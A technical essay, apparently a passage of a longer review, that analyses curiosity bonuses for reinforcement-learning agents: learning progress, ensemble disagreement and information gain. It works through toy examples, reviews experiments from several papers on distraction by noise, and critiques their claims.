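The prediction error in box A starts and ends at zero, so the total reward is 0. In box B, the error starts at 0.25 and ends at zero, for a total of 0.25. The error for the coin in box C starts and ends at 0.25, so the total is 0. A curiosity bonus is supposed to produce these totals. The coin's first two flips lower the agent's reward because they pull its prediction away from a lucky opening guess, and later flips slowly make up the loss.

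The agent can estimate its learning progress from one observation, without keeping an old copy of the model, by measuring its error on a digit before and after training on that digit. Bhaskara and Wang describe this one-step version and object that a single sample gives a noisy estimate. In the box example, it also has a more serious problem that averaging over more samples wouldn't fix.

After n visits, a new digit y moves the agent's prediction from p to p + (y − p)/(n + 3). The gap between the prediction and that digit shrinks by a factor of (n + 2)/(n + 3), so the measured progress is

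(y − p)² × (2n + 5) / (n + 3)²

On the first visit this is 0.25 × 5/9, or 0.139, for both unfamiliar boxes. The table gives expected values for later visits.

| Earlier visits n | Box B, either measure | Coin, fresh digits | Coin, same digit | Coin total so far, same digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | −0.028 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.049 | −0.003 | 0.122 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.362 |
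| 3 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.447 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.741 |

Training moves the prediction towards the digit the agent has just seen, whether or not that digit helps predict the next one. In box B the next digit is the same, so the two measures agree. The coin's next digit is independent, so the agent has only partly memorised an answer it won't need again. On average, two flips yield more reward than box B ever can. For large n, the nth flip yields about 1/(2n), and because the sum of 1/n grows without limit, so does the coin's total.

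The problem is also mild with a tally, because each new digit changes its prediction less than the one before. A learner that always moves its prediction a fixed fraction η of the way towards the new digit never settles. Its same-digit progress, the drop in its error on a digit after learning from that digit, levels off at an average of η/2 per flip. With η = 0.1, that is 0.05 per flip for as long as the agent keeps flipping. A learner that predicts the last digit it saw has no error on a digit it has just stored, so its measured progress equals its whole prediction error, and the noisy television attracts the agent again.

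Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, made a similar objection to comparing errors just before and just after one experience. They argued that the comparison requires a low learning rate, that it fails for methods that memorise examples in one step, and that random fluctuations can distort it.

### A network that predicts the error

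The objection applies less to Schmidhuber's own design, which compares two estimates of error instead of two raw errors. He added a second network, the confidence module C, which receives the same input as the world model M and learns to predict the size of M's error. At each step the agent acts and updates both networks. Its reward is C's estimate of M's error in that situation before the update minus C's estimate after it. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, then chooses actions to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards.

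If C keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the intermediate estimates also cancel when these rewards are summed, leaving C's starting estimate minus its final one. The coin's total reward can never exceed C's starting estimate minus 0.25, because C averages over many flips instead of scoring one flip twice. If C starts at zero for box B, its estimate must rise before it can fall. The agent is then penalised at first for discovering that it predicts the box poorly, and its total reward from the box is zero.

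Schmidhuber also described an alternative in which a network H predicts how the next training step will change M's output. The reward is the absolute value of H's prediction. On the coin, a 1 pushes M's prediction up and a 0 pushes it down, so the expected change is near zero. In box B every push goes the same way, so the changes don't cancel. An agent that took the absolute value of each change before averaging would get a reward for every coin flip.

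He tested the confidence module in a small world of 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic. He measured how well the model predicted the deterministic reactions. Its error fell up to 10 times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve. He compared the method only with random search, so the test doesn't show how well a bonus for plain prediction error would have worked in the same world.

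### Which past errors to compare

A robot that moves among many activities can also mismeasure its progress if it compares its recent average error with its average error a little earlier, regardless of what it was doing at the time. When an agent leaves the coin for box A, for example, its error drops from 0.25 to 0, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that a robot rewarded for progress measured this way would concentrate on switching between activities instead of on the activities themselves.

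Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within a group of similar situations, which they call a region.

1. The robot begins with one region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions.
2. When a region holds too many examples (250, in the settings they discuss), the system splits it in two. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
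3. Each region has its own predictor, called an expert, and its own list of past squared errors.
4. The robot scores progress in a region by how far the smoothed error has fallen.
5. It lists some possible actions and usually picks the one it expects to lead to the most progress.

With the usual settings, step 4 compares the average of the latest 26 errors with the same average 15 visits earlier. Eleven errors appear in both averages and cancel, which leaves the 15 newest and the 15 oldest of 41 errors. If the error falls steadily and the noise in each measurement is independent, the signal-to-noise ratio is about a hundred times higher than for two successive errors. However, the robot needs 41 experiences before it can make a full comparison. A new region shortens this delay by starting with the error list of the region it came from.

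They tested the system on a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat, in an experiment Oudeyer describes in more detail. The robot could turn its head, bite, swing a leg or make sounds. It had a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds when the first robot looked towards it. The first robot began with unorganised movements, then tried its abilities one at a time, and later moved on to more complicated interactions. It spent its early time on what was easy to learn and avoided situations where it could learn nothing. In *R-IAC*, which introduced a successor, Baranès and Oudeyer (2009) argued that the method is particularly suited to spaces with large unlearnable parts.

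Lopes, Lang and colleagues (2012), in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, started from methods with formal guarantees, such as R-MAX, which treats part of the world as known once the agent has collected a fixed amount of data there. A fixed amount is too much for box B and may be too little for something complicated. They replaced this threshold with an estimate of learning progress based on the learner's actual errors. The estimate compares the model's cross-validation error with and without the most recent data. Cross-validation tests the model on an observation left out of training, so memorisation no longer inflates the coin's measured progress.

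None of this carries over easily to a large neural network that learns from images, where regions are hard to define and repeated cross-validation is expensive. Kuno Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, proposed a cheaper comparison called γ-progress. The agent keeps the current forward model and one old model, whose weights are a moving average of past weights:

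θ_old ← γ θ_old + (1 − γ) θ_new

The γ-progress bonus is the old model's error minus the new model's error. When γ is close to 1, the old model lags far behind the new one, so even slow learning has time to produce a difference between their errors. An agent trained with this bonus looked around a simulated room at objects that moved regularly, randomly or somewhat like living things, and it came to pay most attention to the lifelike ones. γ-progress avoids the same-sample problem only if the agent scores an observation before the new model trains on it.

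Forgetting can undermine all of these methods. The cancellation that limits box B to 0.25 depends on the agent's error on the box changing only during visits. A neural network can forget box B while it trains on something else, and then the agent is rewarded again for relearning it. An agent could even gain reward by causing itself to forget. Oudeyer and colleagues give each region a separate expert partly to prevent this.

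### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues replace the old copy of the forward model with a network that predicts the old model's error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), measures error on a logarithmic scale. If an observation has d numbers, the forward model f has a log error of

ε_t = log( ‖ o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t) ‖² / d )

The second network, the error model g, takes the same observation and action and predicts the log error that the forward model would have made before its last update. The bonus is the difference:

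r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

Suppose the earlier forward model has a mean squared error of 0.20 on some transition, and the updated model has an error of 0.10. The bonus is ln 0.20 − ln 0.10, or 0.69. If both models have an error of 0.20, the bonus is zero.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent acts, receives the next observation and computes the current forward model's log error on it.
2. It stores the transition in a replay buffer and the log error in a short queue, which drops its oldest entry when full.
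3. It computes the bonus, or sets it to zero if the queue isn't full yet, and adds β times the bonus to the extrinsic reward.
4. The policy trains on the total reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. Every N steps, the forward model trains on the replay buffer and the error model trains on the queue.

The queue holds errors from before the latest update, so g always lags behind f. Because the agent scores each observation before training on it, LPM measures progress on fresh samples and avoids the memorisation problem. Individual frames of static may be a little easier or harder to predict than average, but these differences cancel out once g has learned the average.

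Despite its name, the "previous model" lags by more than one update. In the test with handwritten digits, the networks update after every step while the queue holds 100 errors, so g learns roughly the average error of the last 100 versions of the forward model. This averaging probably helps, for the same reason that smoothing helped the play-mat robot. One drawback of using a network is that g has to extrapolate to transitions the agent has seldom met. If g overestimates the old error there, the agent receives a bonus for progress it hasn't made.

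With the logarithm, reward depends on proportional improvement, so a fall from 0.0020 to 0.0010 gives the same reward as a fall from 0.20 to 0.10. On box B, the total reward therefore has no limit. The squared error after n visits is 1/(n + 2)², and the total log progress is 2 ln((n + 2)/2), which reaches 12.4 after a thousand visits and keeps growing. The coin's total is still zero, so the agent doesn't prefer noise, but it may linger over details of things it already predicts well. In practice, the bonus ends because real networks eventually stop improving.

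### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues support the bonus with a theorem about information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs. Let θ stand for a possible setting of the model, with beliefs p(θ) before the data D and p(θ | D) after it. They assume that the probability of the data depends on θ only through its mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c × log MSE(θ) + constant

where c is positive. This holds, for example, with n independent observations and Gaussian noise whose variance equals the model's error, in which case c = n/2. Let θ_D be the setting that fits the data best. The theorem concerns the quantity

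r = (average of log MSE(θ) under the earlier beliefs) − log MSE(θ_D)

and states that r is at least as large as the information gain divided by c. It also states that r is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The proof starts by multiplying r by c, which gives the log-probability of the data under θ_D minus the average log-probability under the earlier beliefs. The first term is at least the average log-probability under the new beliefs, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The second term is at most log p(D) by Jensen's inequality, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The product is therefore at least the difference between these two bounds, which is the information gain.

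A lower bound doesn't establish the paper's claim that the bonus is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, with a larger bonus corresponding to a larger reduction in uncertainty. Take c = 1 and two hypotheses that start out equally likely, and suppose the data make one hypothesis's log error 10 lower than the other's. Then r = 5 and the information gain is about 0.69. If the better hypothesis instead starts with a probability of 0.1 and its log error is only 3 lower, then r = 2.7 and the information gain is about 1.00. The bonus is nearly twice as large in the first case, even though the agent's beliefs change less.

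The theorem also evaluates θ_D on the data used to fit it, which is another form of the same-sample measure. As the theorem defines it, r is never negative. But the algorithm scores fresh observations, and its bonus is negative whenever an observation is harder to predict than g estimated. The theorem therefore describes a quantity related to the actual bonus, which avoids noise for a reason the theorem doesn't cover.

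A second theorem, meant to show that the error model is necessary, states that comparing against one old model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. The proof uses an old model that fits the data better than θ_D, but no such model exists if θ_D is the best fit, as the paper recommends in practice. There may still be good reasons to prefer an error model to a saved copy, but they would have to come from experiments, and the paper's experiments don't include a rival method that uses a saved copy.

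### Tests with and without noise

Hou and colleagues compared LPM with two other bonuses over five runs of the test with handwritten digits. The LPM bonus was similar for the predictable image and the random one from the start, and it reached zero after about 150 steps. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which estimates the noise and subtracts it from the error, took about 400 steps and gave the random image a larger bonus for part of that time. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that it estimates to be many steps away from those in the agent's memory, and it kept rewarding the random image throughout. Some early bonus for the random image is justified, since the model can learn what an average digit from 2 to 9 looks like.

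The 3D maze has 2,176 reachable states. In ten runs per condition with no extrinsic reward, LPM covered the most states in both noisy conditions, averaging 1,434 with state noise (the wall of random pixels) and 1,340 with action noise. Without noise, EDT led with 1,276, and LPM covered about 1,269, judging by its overall average of 1,347.6.

A bonus that ignores noise should do about equally well in all three mazes, but LPM covered 165 more states with the noisy wall than without it. The noise may have helped the agent move around, or coverage may vary that much between sets of ten runs. LPM's average lead over the second-best method was smaller, at 95 states (7.6%), so the size of that lead is somewhat uncertain.

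The table gives the full *MountainCar* results as the percentage of bins each agent visited over five runs, with and without the control that triggers noise. "Ensemble" rewards disagreement among several forward models, and EME rewards the distance between successive states.

| Bonus | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4 |
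| Ensemble | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9 |

LPM's score fell the least when noise was added, but without noise it ranked fifth of seven. One would expect this, since without noise every error is a sign of something to learn, and LPM waits for evidence of progress. With noise, it beat the ensemble by 6 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so five runs are too few to tell which method is better. The much larger gap between LPM and inverse-dynamics features is hard to attribute to chance.

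On Atari, Hou and colleagues gave the agents two extra idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. With the noise available, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, the strongest method in the ordinary version of *Space Invaders*, lost its entire score when the noise was available. These games constantly give points for actions like shooting aliens or eating dots, so they test resistance to distraction more than exploration without reward.

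*Montezuma's Revenge* is a harder test of exploration. LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. LPM's bonus faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it entered an unfamiliar area at around 20 million steps. But the original RND agents trained for nearly 2 billion frames. Even at four frames per step, this comparison covers only about the first tenth of that training, so it is weak evidence of which method would eventually get further.

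LPM had no clear advantage in *Lava Crossing*, a grid world where careless exploration kills the agent. Its success rate was comparable to that of ICM, the bonus based on inverse-dynamics features. Overall, the results give good reason to use LPM when an agent can trigger noise, but little reason to use it when there is no noise.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Hou and colleagues say they took the idea from evidence about people. The underlying claim, which Oudeyer calls the learning progress hypothesis, is that living creatures estimate how fast they are improving at each available activity and favour those where they improve fastest. He cites some suggestive studies. LouAnn Gerken and colleagues found in 2011 that 17-month-olds attend more to artificial language patterns they can learn than to ones they can't. In a 2014 study, adults who were free to choose among tasks tended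 to begin with easy ones and settle on those slightly beyond their current skill. A preference for moderate difficulty would explain the second result just as well, even if the adults weren't tracking their progress.

Alexandr Ten and colleagues tested this more directly in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021). Participants chose freely among several guessing games of different difficulty, including a random one that nobody could learn. The statistical models that best predicted their choices included both learning progress and competence, which is how often a person was currently right. People used competence to avoid games that were too easy. The study therefore supports learning progress as one influence on what people choose to practise, but gives less support to an agent that follows progress alone.

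In other experiments, people behaved more like the agent in front of the television. In *The curse of optimism*, Alireza Modirshanechi, Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues (2022) had participants search for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that contained no reward. Participants kept returning to that region, especially those who were more optimistic about finding further rewards. Their behavior matched algorithms that seek novelty better than algorithms that seek surprise or information gain.

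The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of randomness. A random guessing game keeps producing the same few outcomes, and a person can soon tell that their success rate isn't improving. A random region with many different places keeps producing unfamiliar sights, like the 200-bit television, where every picture counts as new under a measure of novelty. People may also have had a sensible reason to return to the region, since they couldn't be sure it held no reward.

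### Learning progress in language-model agents

Loris Gaven and colleagues applied learning progress to a language-model agent in *MAGELLAN* (2025). The agent practises goals written in text, from a very large set that includes many impossible ones. Measuring progress on each goal separately would take far too many attempts, so MAGELLAN trains an estimator to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal. It measures progress by comparing the current estimate with one from an earlier version of the estimator. Goals with similar meanings get similar estimates, so practice on one also updates the estimates for others like it.

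This serves the same purpose as the regions on the play mat, but it uses the language model's measure of similarity instead of dividing up sensor space. Gaven and colleagues report that MAGELLAN was the only method they tested that let the agent master the whole goal space as it changed. However, impossible goals are a form of noise that is easy to handle, because the agent fails every time and the estimate stays near zero. A goal that the agent achieved at random would be more like the coin.

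Far fewer language-model agents work this way than the word "curious" in their descriptions would suggest. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper that counts Schmidhuber among its co-authors, argue that current agents explore by chance. During a task, a language model's weights don't change. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers or searching a tree of possibilities produces more varied behaviour from the same fixed model. They would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that do four things:

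- They predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions.
- They improve those predictions from what the agent observes during the task.
- They choose actions according to where the predictions are likely to improve.
- They keep the improvement after the original observations have left the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once.

A fifth requirement, that the agent chooses what to investigate, applies only to open-ended research. The list excludes bonuses for surprising wording, because they measure the model's own output. It also excludes agents that store notes on past failures, unless the system also predicts outcomes and checks those predictions.

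One objection is that a language model's predictions improve during a task, because each observation joins the text it works from. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two requirements, but reply that the improvement doesn't guide what the agent does next and disappears when the text no longer fits in the model's context window. They also cite a 2026 attempt to reward an agent for a fixed model's learning progress, which worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

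Much of this is a dispute about a word, and an agent that fails the test may still be useful. But the requirements distinguish trying many actions from learning from them, which are easy to confuse. They help less against noise, because Amayuelas and colleagues allow the third requirement to be based on prediction error, learning progress or information gain. An agent could therefore meet all four requirements and still watch static.

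WorldLLM, one of their own examples, illustrates the difficulty. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as it observes more. Prediction error worked best as its reward, and a version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. Their proposed test for the second requirement does at least avoid the same-sample mistake. It checks whether the agent's error falls on held-out responses, and whether it falls further than that of a control agent that never received the new observations.

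## Rewarding disagreement among models

Another remedy is to compare several models with each other, rather than comparing one model with an older version of itself as learning progress does. The agent trains a group of forward models, called an ensemble, and earns a bonus wherever their predictions differ. Where the agent has little data, the predictions differ because the models started with different random weights. With enough data the predictions should converge, even on random static, because each model should learn to predict the same average.

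Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, adapted this idea from query by committee, a method for choosing which examples a person should label next. A committee of classifiers predicts the label of each example, and the person labels those on which the committee disagrees most. In the version for exploration:

1. The agent gives each of K forward models different starting weights. (Pathak and colleagues used five models.)
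2. In each round of training, every model gets its own random sample of the agent's transitions, drawn with replacement. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
3. For the current observation and action, each model predicts the features of the next observation.
4. The bonus is the variance of these predictions:

r_t = (1/K) Σ_k ‖ f_k(φ(o_t), a_t) − f̄ ‖²

Here f̄ is the average of the K predictions. Unlike prediction error, the bonus doesn't depend on the next observation, so the agent can compute it for an action before taking that action.

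### Which part of the variance earns the reward

Suppose model k predicts an outcome with mean μ_k and noise variance σ_k², and the agent trusts all K models equally. The total variance it should expect is then

total variance = average of σ_k² + average of (μ_k − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the models themselves predict, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the spread of their means, which is epistemic uncertainty, and the agent is paid only for this part.

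The bonus has to measure the spread of the models' predictions, not the spread of their errors. If two models predict 0.3 and 0.7 and the outcome is 0.5, both have a squared error of 0.04, so the variance of their errors is zero even though they disagree. Pathak and colleagues tested on Atari games a bonus based on the variance of the errors, and it did much worse.

### Two predictors on the three boxes

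In the box example, suppose the agent keeps two predictors for each unfamiliar box. One starts at 0.75 and the other at 0.25, and each opening guess carries the weight of four observed digits. After n visits they predict

p_1 = (ones seen + 3) / (n + 4)

p_2 = (ones seen + 1) / (n + 4)

The two predictions differ by 2/(n + 4), so each is 1/(n + 4) from their average, and their variance is 1/(n + 4)². This doesn't depend on which digits came up. The bonus is therefore exactly the same for box B and for the coin in box C. (Both predictors already predict 0 for box A, which pays nothing.)

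On the first visit, the average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Each predictor's expected noise variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and the remaining 0.0625 is disagreement. Over any number of visits, each box can yield a total reward of at most 0.284, so the agent eventually loses interest in the coin. But this agent never prefers box B to the coin, whereas an agent rewarded for learning progress on fresh digits does.

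The result changes if the two predictors train on different digits. Suppose the agent gives each new digit to only one of them, in turn. On box B this makes no difference, because every digit is a 1. On the coin, one predictor may happen to see more ones than the other. When each has trained on n digits of its own, their expected variance is

(1 + n/8) / (n + 4)²

| Digits per predictor n | Box B, shared or separate digits | Coin, shared digits | Coin, separate digits |
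|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0.0281 |
| 8 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0139 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

With separate digits, the bonus for the coin falls roughly as 1/(8n), and its total grows without limit, though very slowly. The bonus now favours the coin over box B. Bootstrap samples have a similar effect, because each model sees a somewhat different mix of outcomes.

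This extra disagreement reflects uncertainty about the coin's bias. After 100 flips, an estimate of the bias is still typically off by about 0.05, while 100 ones in a row leave little doubt about box B. An agent can learn the coin's bias, though doing so isn't worth much of its time.

### Random digits, a television and sticky actions

Pathak and colleagues introduced a handwritten-digit test that later studies of noise reused. In that test, prediction error stayed higher for random transitions than for predictable ones, however long the model trained. Disagreement among the models fell almost to zero for both.

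They then used the television maze, where their agent could start anywhere. Disagreement did about as well as prediction error in random features when the television was absent, and better when it was present. Like the original experiment, this one measured only how well the agents found the goal.

They also tested Atari games with sticky actions, which in their version repeated the previous action half the time. Disagreement outperformed the earlier bonuses, though in *Pong* it started a little more slowly than prediction error in random features. In the ordinary versions of the games, in most cases it did as well as the other bonuses or slightly better. The paper shows these results as learning curves without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

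Disagreement can also come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to get several different predictions from it. Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble, but it did worse in the sticky games. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dropout doesn't capture uncertainty well in practice.

### Training the policy through the bonus

Reinforcement learning normally treats a reward as a single number, which shows that one action earned more than another but not how to change an action to earn more. Disagreement provides more information because it is computed from the agent's own networks. The agent can calculate how a small change in the action would change each model's prediction, and adjust the policy directly to increase the disagreement. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning.

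Pathak and colleagues first tried this with a simulated robot arm and one object on a table. Each action combined one of 224 × 224 positions, one of 16 angles, and either a grasp or a push, for about 1.6 million possible actions. Training the policy directly was about ten times faster than training it on the same bonus with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm.

A real robot arm then practised with three objects at a time from a set of 20. After 700 interactions, Pathak and colleagues tested it for 80 steps on objects it had never seen. The arm touched an object in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The prediction-error policy was trained with REINFORCE, so it differed in both the bonus and the training method. The simulation results suggest that the training method accounts for much of the gap.

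Direct training works best when the effects of an action appear immediately. Over longer periods, the models have to predict from their own predictions, and their errors accumulate. Pathak and colleagues tested direct training only over short horizons. In the racing game *Enduro*, they combined it with reinforcement learning, which handled the longer-term consequences.

### Information gain

Disagreement is a practical substitute for information gain. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, show the connection. Before an action, the agent can't know how much the next observation will change its beliefs, but it can calculate the expected change:

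expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, and each prediction is a probability distribution over what comes next. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was right. Their difference, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the models disagree.

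If one predictor gives the outcome a probability of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.25, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each predictor's own distribution has an entropy of 0.562 nats, so the expected information gain is the difference, 0.131 nats. If both predicted 0.5, the expected gain would be zero, even though the outcome would be just as uncertain.

The idea is much older than neural-network ensembles. Dennis Lindley used expected information gain in 1956 to measure the value of an experiment. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made information gain a reward for reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (1995). *VIME* extended it to neural networks by keeping a probability distribution over the weights of the forward model, then approximating how far each new experience changed that distribution.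 *VIME* rewards the agent after the observation, so the agent must first come across something informative by chance.

A more recent method, *MaxInfoRL* (2024) by Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, estimates information gain with an ensemble. It adds this estimate to standard algorithms that also pursue the task's reward, and adjusts the balance between information gain and reward during training.

Even exact information gain doesn't single out the learnable box. If the agent starts by believing that all biases are equally likely, then after n visits the expected gain from one more is about 0.5/n on the coin and 0.42/n on box B. After 100 visits, these are 0.0049 and 0.0041. The gain on box B stays this high because the agent allows for a small chance of seeing a 0, from which it would learn a great deal.

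That 0 never comes, so the gain the agent actually gets from box B falls much faster, as about 1/(2n²), and adds up to at most 0.42. The total gain from the coin grows without limit, as half the logarithm of n. An agent with unlimited time and nothing else to study would therefore return to the coin, for smaller and smaller rewards.

Variance and information gain also treat noisy sources differently. Suppose the agent is unsure of the average output of some source, its uncertainty about that average has variance s², and each observation adds Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². One observation then yields an information gain of

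½ ln(1 + s²/σ²)

A disagreement bonus equals s², the variance of the models' predictions, regardless of the noise variance σ². When s² is 1, the bonus is the same whether σ² is 1 or 100, but an observation yields 0.35 nats of information in the first case and only 0.005 in the second.

The difference grows with more data. After n observations, s² is about σ²/n, so information gain is about 1/(2n) for every source, while the disagreement among models trained on separate samples is proportional to the noise variance. A source with 100 times the noise variance therefore gives 100 times the disagreement bonus after the same number of observations.

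In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) derive a variance bonus from information gain by giving every model the same fixed noise variance. The second entropy term in the information gain, which is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, is then constant, so the bonus depends only on the spread of their means. They point out that the bonus still measures information about the mean when the real noise varies from place to place. It gives the agent no reason to learn how noisy each place is, and it doesn't account for the fact that a single observation provides less information about the mean where there is more noise.

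### Planning towards disagreement

Because the agent can compute disagreement without acting, it can plan a route to places where its models will disagree. In MAX, a method by Shyam and colleagues, the agent simulates what might happen next at each stage, picking one of its models at random for every simulated step. It trains an exploration policy to maximize the expected information gain in these simulations, then acts in the real environment and retrains the models on the result.

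The first test of MAX used a chain of 50 states in which the agent moved left or right. In about half the states the two actions had swapped effects, so the agent could not cross the chain by always choosing "right". MAX had tried every transition after about 15 episodes. Two rival methods had tried only 40% after 60 episodes, even though one of them received its novelty bonus from a perfect record of past transitions. The rivals were also trying to collect the task's reward, while MAX only explored.

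Shyam and colleagues then turned the leftmost state of the chain into a trap, where every action was equally likely to leave the agent in place or move it one step to the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. They explain that the models' predictions depended on which outcomes they had trained on, so the models disagreed about the trap. The trap was also close to the start, and this disagreement outweighed the weaker uncertainty at the far end.

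MAX, controlling a simulated four-legged robot, reached the far end of a U-shaped maze in 40 episodes. Methods that learned only from past experience were about halfway by then. Shyam and colleagues had added a little noise to the robot's movements, and they attribute the poor result of the prediction-error bonus to this noise.

MAX can also overvalue its plans, because it doesn't account for what it will learn along the way. In the chain, it sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states, counting the same uncertainty several times, even though one visit to each would have removed most of it.

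Sekar and colleagues extended planning to camera images with Plan2Explore. The agent learns a world model that predicts compact features of future images, and five small networks predict the next features from the model's current state. The agent trains its exploration policy entirely on sequences generated by the world model, with the five networks' disagreement as the reward. Afterwards, it receives the reward function for a task and trains a second policy, again on generated sequences, without further practice in the environment.

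They tested it on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a stick figure walk or balancing a pole, with three runs per task and a maximum score of 1,000. The first column of the table gives the average score over all 20 tasks. The second covers only the eight tasks on which they ran every method.

| Method of exploration | All 20 tasks | 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 637 |
| Prediction error, with the same planning | 489 | 442 |
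| Disagreement, planning one step ahead | not tested | 227 |
| MAX, adapted to images | not tested | 172 |
| Random actions | 342 | 218 |
| Dreamer, given the task reward throughout | 695 | 702 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of the score of Dreamer, which knew the task from the beginning, though Sekar and colleagues say that it almost matches Dreamer. Plan2Explore beat prediction error on 12 of the 20 tasks, and nearly half of its average lead over prediction error comes from one of them, swinging up a pendulum.

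The larger effect comes from planning. With a horizon of one step, the same disagreement bonus did barely better than random actions. None of the tasks included a television or any other added source of noise, so the results are little evidence of resistance to distraction. But they do show that disagreement can lead an agent to data that is useful for many tasks. For example, a Dreamer agent trained only on running forwards couldn't run backwards or do a flip, while an agent trained with Plan2Explore did well at both.

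Robotics researchers have built on both ideas. In *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022), a robot plans 20 steps ahead to maximise the expected task reward plus a weighted information gain from an ensemble. It then takes the first action and plans again. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses curiosity from a world model to choose experiences that will improve a robot's vision.

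### Cost, early agreement and slow convergence

Training several models takes more computation than training one. Hou and colleagues raise this objection to ensembles and to methods such as *VIME* that keep a full distribution over a network's weights. The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the design. In its maze experiment, MAX used 32 networks with four hidden layers each and retrained them from scratch every 25 steps. In Plan2Explore, the five networks are small and share the features of one large world model, and Sekar and colleagues report that they add little computation.

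A more serious problem is that the models may agree before they have learned anything. If both predictors in the box example started at 0.5 and trained on the same digits, their disagreement would always be zero, and the agent would get no reward for opening box B. Neural networks with different starting weights can also make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar place. Training each model on a different bootstrap sample helps keep their predictions different. Osband and colleagues also add a different fixed random network to each model, which helps for the same reason.

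Models can also agree because they share a limitation. If every model sees only the current state of the lamp that repeats off, off, on, on, they all learn to predict a 1/2 chance that it will be on next, and the bonus disappears. The agent doesn't get trapped by the lamp, but it has no reason to look for the pattern. Pathak and colleagues consider a similar case an advantage, because a robot playing with a bunch of keys can't predict where each key will land and is better off moving to another object.

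High-dimensional noise causes the opposite failure, in which the models keep disagreeing. Suppose a screen has 7,056 pixels, each black or white at random. If two models each estimate the average of every pixel from their own n frames, the expected variance between their predictions, summed over all pixels, is about 882/n. If the two models instead predict a four-pixel ball in positions that don't overlap, the summed variance is 2. The static therefore produces a larger reward than the disagreement about the ball until each model has seen about 441 frames.

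A neural network may need far more than that, because it also receives the current frame of static as input. Each frame is new, so every model has to extrapolate, and models with different weights extrapolate differently. This may be why later researchers have found that noise can trap agents that use ensembles.

Hou and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a lot of data to distinguish noise from ignorance, so noise dominates early exploration. In their *MountainCar* experiments, the ensemble lost a third of its coverage when the agent could trigger noise, which is consistent with this objection. But even an ideal agent can't avoid some delay, as with the coin in box C.

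The delay can be short when the noise is simple. Mavor-Parker and colleagues simulated an agent that chose between sampling a smooth curve and sampling random numbers. Its reward was ensemble disagreement, which faded for both sources. The random source produced single numbers, so it was closer to the coin than to a television.

### Disagreement in language models

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) use disagreement to train language models on mathematics problems. They first tried to count how often the model had produced similar answers, but their measure of similarity put most answers into the same few groups. They then tried two bonuses that come from the training process.

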